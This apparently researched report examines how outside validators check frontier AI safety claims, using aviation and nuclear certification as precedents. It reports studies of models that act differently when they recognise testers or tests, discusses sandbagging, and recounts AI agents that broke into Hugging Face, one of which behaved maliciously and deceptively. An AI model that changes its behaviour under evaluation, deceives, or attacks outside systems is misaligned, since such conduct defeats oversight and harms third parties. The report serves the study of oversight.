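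Tests can also overstate how often a system fails. Auditors often search for failures deliberately, so a high failure rate in their tests may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies it reports from such searches because the scenarios may fit some models better than others.

Failure rates also leave out severity, so a developer could halve the number of mistakes and still see the total harm grow. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer and Meinke analysed 25,400 coding sessions by AI agents at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. Two statistical distributions fit the data well, but with 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest one would typically cost about $10,000 under one distribution and about $760,000 under the other.

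### Models that recognise the tester or the test

An AI model may behave differently for an inspector than for other users. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Some coding tools give the model the user's email address, so the researchers could present the same tasks to Claude under 280 identities. They used 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and, as the baseline, 70 ordinary Americans.

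Claude predicted its own choice in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was in that prediction. It also estimated its chances of solving very hard exam questions, graded other answers out of ten, and responded to borderline harmful requests. There were 100 items per task for each identity, and the right response did not depend directly on who was asking.

On average the differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points and its grades fell by 0.11 of a point. It refused outright about as often as before. Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.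 For Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13.

The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. When the researchers repeated the full experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell ranked only 45th, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest effect.

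Claude's written reasoning referred to a recognisable user in only 0.84% of the trials in the main experiment, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have missed the effect. Some older models mentioned the user more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning traces, compared with under 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models.

Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, and two of the four tasks measured Claude's reports about itself, which may differ from its behaviour. The result still matters for validation, because a model might recognise a user who works for a well-known safety organisation. Using a false name doesn't fully solve the problem, because the many evaluations that already use invented people and companies would miss any behaviour that appears only with real ones.

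Models increasingly recognise both tests and testers. To measure this, Anthropic has an investigator review transcripts of its automated audits, using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold for a real effect on a choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent Anthropic models.

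Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct for the effect. Discarding the affected transcripts may well remove the tests that matter most, because the tests a model recognises are probably not a random selection. A scenario in which an agent gets an easy chance to steal its own weights looks much more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. The smaller sample would matter less. If 430 of 1,000 clean tests are discarded, the other 570 still support a bound of about 0.5%, which isn't much worse than 0.3%.

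### Safety cases and METR's October review

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers and their critics have started to combine several kinds in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe from this model is low" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then challenge one step at a time. Anthropic published an early example in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

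The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. They include the claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment.

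A safety case can be stronger than any single argument in it, but a flaw shared by several arguments can weaken it. Anthropic combines four arguments to conclude that undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It judges that experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". If, for illustration, each line of evidence had a 30% chance of missing a serious problem and the four failed independently, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If they shared one flaw, that chance could be as high as 30%. Test recognition could be such a flaw, because it would affect both the tests of the current models and some of the experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists more widespread test recognition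 among the limitations of its argument.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review that METR published on 20 October, examines whether Anthropic justified its claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The three reviewers, all METR staff, describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not check the transcripts and test results behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

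Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on the part of the safety case that will stop being true soonest, since each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

They could not confirm that the models were aligned, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. This is perhaps the more serious criticism, because a method that would give the same result whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence that it is low. They also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on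 examples that appear only in the internal version.

METR had reached a similar judgment in an earlier review. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. In both reviews, the conclusion seemed right but the published argument did not prove it. If a validator reports only whether a conclusion is right, readers won't learn whether the published argument supports it.

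### A certificate or a degree of confidence?

People who want certificates for AI models usually want a pass or fail result, and there are good reasons for this. A regulator has to either allow a release or stop it. If the pass mark is published, companies know in advance what they must achieve, and outsiders can check whether the assessor applied it properly. A graded judgement is easier to fudge. One reader could take a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, so METR and Anthropic could agree that a risk is "low" while disagreeing about its probability.

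Grades are also hard to check from outside. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access to the company's data than the October review had. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help competitors, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

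The argument for grades instead of a pass or a fail is that the evidence doesn't yet support anything firmer. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. A pass or a fail would hide this uncertainty. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's graded judgement that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which left the yes-or-no judgement in doubt.

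Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state a level of assurance with their findings. Readers would then know how much to rely on an audit, but somebody must still decide how much assurance is enough to release a system.

A pass or fail already makes sense for narrow claims. An assessor can certify that a company ran its promised tests on the version it released, that the classifiers were on throughout, or that a named team spent 200 hours trying to break them and failed. Certifying that a frontier model is safe would be premature. In July 2026, such a certificate would have rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and it would have needed to expire by the time a more capable model arrived.

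## What access and skills would outside validators need?

The access that validators need depends on the claim they are checking. Anyone with a customer account can show that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, but validators must see a company's logs to certify that its classifiers were on all year. Deeper access lets validators check more claims but exposes more of the company's secrets.

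### What each kind of access can show

Black-box access lets outsiders send a model prompts and read its answers through the public interface. Most outside evaluators of frontier models get nothing more, according to Brundage and colleagues. This access is enough to prove that a product will give harmful help. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to decline, or a classifier may have blocked the answer. Only a lack of knowledge would still protect the public if an attacker got past the safeguards.

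Testers can separate these explanations if the company lets them switch off the classifiers or gives them a "helpful-only" model without guardrails. They can then check claims about the worst the model could do, and measure how much the safeguards contribute by comparing its score with the public product's.

Validators can check some claims only if they have access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity. Testers call full access of this kind white-box and partial access gray-box. Such access helps them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and lets them give the model extra training to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They can also check that the model they audited is the one customers are using.

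Even complete access to a model reveals little about the company's conduct. To check that a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own release rules, an outsider needs test logs, incident reports and records of decisions. METR has had some access to internal documents. For one review of Anthropic's February risk report, it used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A reviewer can use such documents to find flaws in an argument, but not to discover an incident that nobody recorded.

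Staff interviews can show whether people follow the written policy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that having a million documents doesn't help an auditor get more done than having none.

The hardest systems to check are those a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor could rightly approve a company's main product and miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions. To rule out such a model, an auditor would have to account for the company's computing power, because training a large secret model would use a lot of it. This is technically difficult, and auditors doing less thorough audits will probably have to rely on what the company tells them.

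Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security firm XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also thinks testing a model alone is too narrow. Black-box tests can reveal a dangerous ability, he said in an interview summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. But to judge whether the whole system is dangerous, testers may need to see the model's instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and logs of what it tried to do. Even then, they might never trigger the combination of conditions under which a serious risk appears.

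### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
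| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some model internals; full safety cases; samples of logs; interviews across departments | Problems in systems they did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
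| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they could report reproducing the company's tests and confirming that it followed its release rules. An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company and should catch most attempts to hide something. AAL-4 is meant to convince people who expect the company to cheat, and might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

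Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

AAL-1 describes the best current practice, and most assessments fall short of it. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments up to December 2025 were usually done only once, although companies kept changing their systems. Assessors focused on models and paid much less attention to how companies make decisions or manage risk. Public reports often left out the methods, and some did not name the outside evaluator.

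### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Outsiders would struggle to verify such a slowdown, so he wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models.

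At Anthropic, outside validators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Amodei conceded that Anthropic's existing reports, though hundreds of pages long, have a basic weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily a complete one.

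Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who are given company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

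This arrangement probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The access is continuous and covers unfinished models, but AAL-3 auditors could examine anything they chose, and an oversight body would receive their unredacted reports.

Chiodo objects that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. They get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and soon the staff are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". (Critics of METR also point to existing personal ties between its staff and people at AI companies.)

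The objection is serious, but Chiodo's own view that auditors chiefly need access to people makes some closeness hard to avoid. One partial remedy is to embed several organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements, as more than 100 researchers and practitioners recommended in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An evaluator who had grown too friendly would then risk being contradicted by a less friendly one. Many of the signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in wider access, but this recommendation would also expose their own work to criticism.

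Amodei cited banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the comparison fails because bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. She said that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. She also acknowledged that critics often accuse bank supervisors of growing too close to the banks.

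But an internal compliance department can't normally publish its findings, so much of the plan's value depends on the limits on redaction. Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, whatever the technical justification.

Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment of the company's AI research support Edwards. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It has a commercial reason to do this, since it competes with those developers. If Amodei is right that AI is advancing too fast, it also has a safety reason, and an outsider can't tell which of the two led to a particular redaction.

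METR did have some protection, because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. In its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria, so readers could at least learn whether an outsider found them reasonable.

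Stricter rules are possible. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for time-limited redactions and for evaluators to have direct access to the company's board. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Either proposal would leave fewer secrets known only to the company's managers and the evaluators, though the public would still have to wait.

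All this access is voluntary, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Three days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Amodei has since moved towards compulsory access, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

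### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside researchers published separate findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The three investigators behind METR's report spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined as a contractor. METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. These terms appear in the report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

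OpenAI also set the period that the investigators concentrated on, 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly accommodating. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. But the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore had no way to test what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances and could only read what it had done.

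The records were also too long for three people to read. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on an Italian technology site. METR relied heavily on AI to read the records, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One AI analyst's summary failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR found no specific evidence that this was deliberate, but an investigator would normally avoid asking a participant to summarise the evidence.

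The investigation gave the public an outside account of how the agents behaved and reasoned during one week, but it could not show whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. It also covered less than METR had asked for shortly after the incident. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to investigate what drove the agents in serious cases and how training and deployment had produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers in charge. The team studied the agents' motives but had little chance to trace them back to training.

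OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold a dangerous model, but its reasons for excluding the earlier training incidents are less obvious. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues propose a rule borrowed from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Under that rule, investigators who were limited to certain dates could count the restriction against the company in their report.

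### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a rival could save months of work by learning how the model was trained. Other industries share sensitive information under controlled conditions. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" can examine documents that neither company's decision-makers are allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices it issues.

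Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company learns them, it can train its model to answer them, and future scores will mean little. AVERI, an auditing research institute that Miles Brundage runs, tried to protect both sides' secrets in a pilot with Google, using a "double-blind" method that the two organisations described in August 2026.

In a pilot, AVERI tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights, using prompts that Google was not allowed to see. Google could hide only approved parts of its code, and the hardware produced evidence of what software was running. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the pilot left some things unverified and that AVERI still had to trust Google at some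 points.

The method could let an auditor reuse good capability-test questions without leaking them. It is less useful for the other things validators want to know, because an auditor can't interview staff or follow up a strange remark in meeting minutes through an encrypted channel that hides each side's information from the other.

### The validator as a target

A validator that works with several AI companies may hold secrets from all of them. METR's most sensitive data include information about model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. It also holds credentials for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards. METR (2026) described two security incidents earlier that year that it considered near misses.

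In March an attacker stole a METR key that gave access to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use models heavily. The developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive data that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. After a tip-off about the attackers' campaign, METR shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. METR believes the attackers never accessed any sensitive data. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public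 systems from its internal ones.

This weakens the case for giving many validators copies of the same secrets. If five organisations each had a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Embedding validators in the company reduces the danger if the material stays on the company's own machines. Embedding may therefore be among the most secure arrangements, although Chiodo and Edwards consider it the worst for impartiality.

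### People, money and time

Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Chiodo goes further. He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Six people can't meet that standard at a company like Anthropic, and Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check.

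If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted a team as large as METR's, the teams would need 36 evaluators in total. Three such teams per company, to cover different risks and allow for disagreement, would need 108. That isn't many people for an industry of this size, but the evaluators would need rare skills, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

Money looks less scarce. AAL-3 audits of six companies would cost $30 million a year, assuming an illustrative $5 million for each company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which is at least $400 million a year on average between them. But validators may not be able to accept much of that money without compromising their independence, and Anthropic acknowledges there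 is no settled system for funding them.

Audits also have to keep up with new releases. If an audit starts on release day and takes three months, but the company replaces the model after four, the findings are current for only one month. METR's recent work has been somewhat faster. Its Hugging Face report appeared about six weeks after the period it covered, and its assessment of Anthropic's research in October came out on 5 November. An embedded team can start before a model is finished, which may be the best practical argument for embedding.

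AI can help a small team work faster, but it can be expensive. METR's three investigators spent no more than 18 person-days on site and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI at list prices, which OpenAI covered. People still had to check the AI's output, and at least some of that checking should use models from a developer that isn't under investigation.

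## How are aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines certified?

People who want compulsory checks on AI often point to industries that already have them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed.

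In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, a public agency makes the final decision. It decides what evidence it needs and whether the results are good enough, but companies do most of the testing and pay for it. In some other fields, such as company accounts and, in Europe, many medical devices, the company hires a private checker instead.

### Aviation, from drawing board to accident

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer starts by describing the aircraft and applying for two approvals, a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. It writes most of these rules in advance, after public comment, but it can add special conditions for features that the rules don't cover. It can also grant exemptions or accept another method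 that is equally safe.

Next, the manufacturer drafts a plan for each regulation, stating which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show compliance. The FAA must find the plan technically sound. It also audits the factory while the manufacturer prepares for production. In the test phase, the manufacturer supplies engineering data and flies the aircraft. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, and the agency oversees the official test flights. If the design meets the certification basis, the FAA issues the type certificate.

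A factory can build a good design badly, so the production certificate depends on the manufacturer's quality system. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the agency also issues a record of which products the factory may make. Every finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. These checks can fail. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out four bolts that the approved design required.

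Certification continues after the aircraft enters service. Airlines and manufacturers report faults, and the FAA can ground a whole fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change something. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't write rules or approve aircraft, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. After battery fires grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, the Board concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

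Aircraft certification has had very good results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The review was set up after two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months.

### Letting the manufacturer check itself

The FAA has never had enough specialists to check everything itself, and for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry. Since 2005 it has used the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, in which a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design comply with the rules. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep the new or safety-critical ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about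 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). That month Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

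The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their different position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

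In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing's FAA representatives had passed the test result on to the FAA.

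A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots an emergency procedure and left the aircraft in service. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did.

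### What the inquiries concluded

The official inquiries agreed that the FAA had understood MCAS poorly, but disagreed about delegation. The House investigation, which Democratic staff wrote, blamed excessive delegation and regulatory capture. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. In this case, the FAA's Boeing office had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

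Some of the House's own evidence fits the second view better. It describes cases, including one about lightning protection on the 787, in which FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who had judged a Boeing design unsafe. Those managers were public officials, so taking work back from Boeing would have sent more decisions to the same people.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which is probably the most important finding for AI. The reviewers from foreign authorities and NASA concluded that rules can't foresee every interaction between the parts of a complex system, so an aircraft can comply with all the rules and still be unsafe. In the terms used for AI protocols, the FAA had verified compliance with a protocol that nobody had validated for software like MCAS.

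The rules for modified aircraft made this worse. The MAX was the twelfth variant of a design the FAA first certified in 1967, and unchanged parts could meet older standards. Boeing also won an exception to a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, partly by citing the cost. Reviewers assessed the changes piece by piece, and Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted.

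### What changed in 2020

On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a new law required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved procedures, with some exceptions. Congress removed that requirement in December 2020, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but restricted it. According to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*, the FAA may no longer delegate approval of key safety design features, and it must directly authorise each employee in a manufacturer's unit. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* adds that FAA safety advisers must keep in touch with those employees, and that supervisors who unduly pressure them risk civil penalties. The Congressional Research Service's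 *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the law also prohibits giving these employees unrelated work that interferes with their certification duties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and run a formal system for managing safety risks.

It is hard to tell how well the reform has worked, because fatal crashes were already so rare that several years without one prove little. There are reasons for doubt. According to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, while the FAA was rechecking the MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. A separate technical board found the redesigned software compliant and safe, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule for modified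 aircraft.

In July, after reviewing Boeing's production and quality systems for eight months, the FAA also let the company resume certifying its own newly built 737 MAXs and 787s as airworthy (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In October it approved the largest version of the MAX, the MAX 10, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The 2020 law would have required a modern crew-alerting system on any aircraft approved after 2022, but Congress exempted the MAX and required smaller improvements across the fleet instead. The MAX 10's approval triggered those requirements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

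### Licensing a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the safety rules for reactors and licenses them. Under the older procedure, a company needs a permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. A newer procedure combines the two and lets a supplier get approval for a standard design that it can use at many sites.

The applicant must show that the plant would survive a set of hypothetical accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) question the analysis, repeat some of the calculations and publish their evaluation. The law also requires a review by a committee of outside experts. Local residents and campaigners can contest the application at a hearing. The applicant pays roughly $300 an hour for the NRC's time, on top of its own costs. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million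 preparing its first design application, and the NRC's technical review took three and a half years.

Engineers can't test hundreds of reactors to failure to measure how often they melt down, so much of the safety evidence comes from calculation. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without such damage, or more than 300 years for the American fleet. Engineers instead break an accident down into the failures that would have to occur together. If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both should fail about once in a million attempts.

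The weak point is the assumption that components fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. But engineers at least know how often pumps and valves fail, and can look for events that would disable several at once. No one has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

After a plant opens, the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at the site. They can go where they like without notice, and the NRC normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. These inspectors are perhaps a better precedent for Anthropic's embedded evaluators than bank supervisors are, because they are at one site every day, but they differ from the evaluators in working for an agency that can shut the plant.

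Strict licensing also has drawbacks. The NRC authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that gap, but critics also blame slow and expensive reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. A regulator that delays a safe reactor may cause harm by keeping coal plants open, and that harm would not appear in accident reports.

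### INPO and the power of embarrassment

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Operators at another plant had made a similar mistake with a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but had recovered in time. The lesson never reached Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought that regulations alone could not make plants safe, and that very long and complicated ones could make plants less safe by distracting people from safety.

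Before the end of the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, compares their work with the industry's best practice, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also circulates reports of near misses so that other plants can avoid the same errors.

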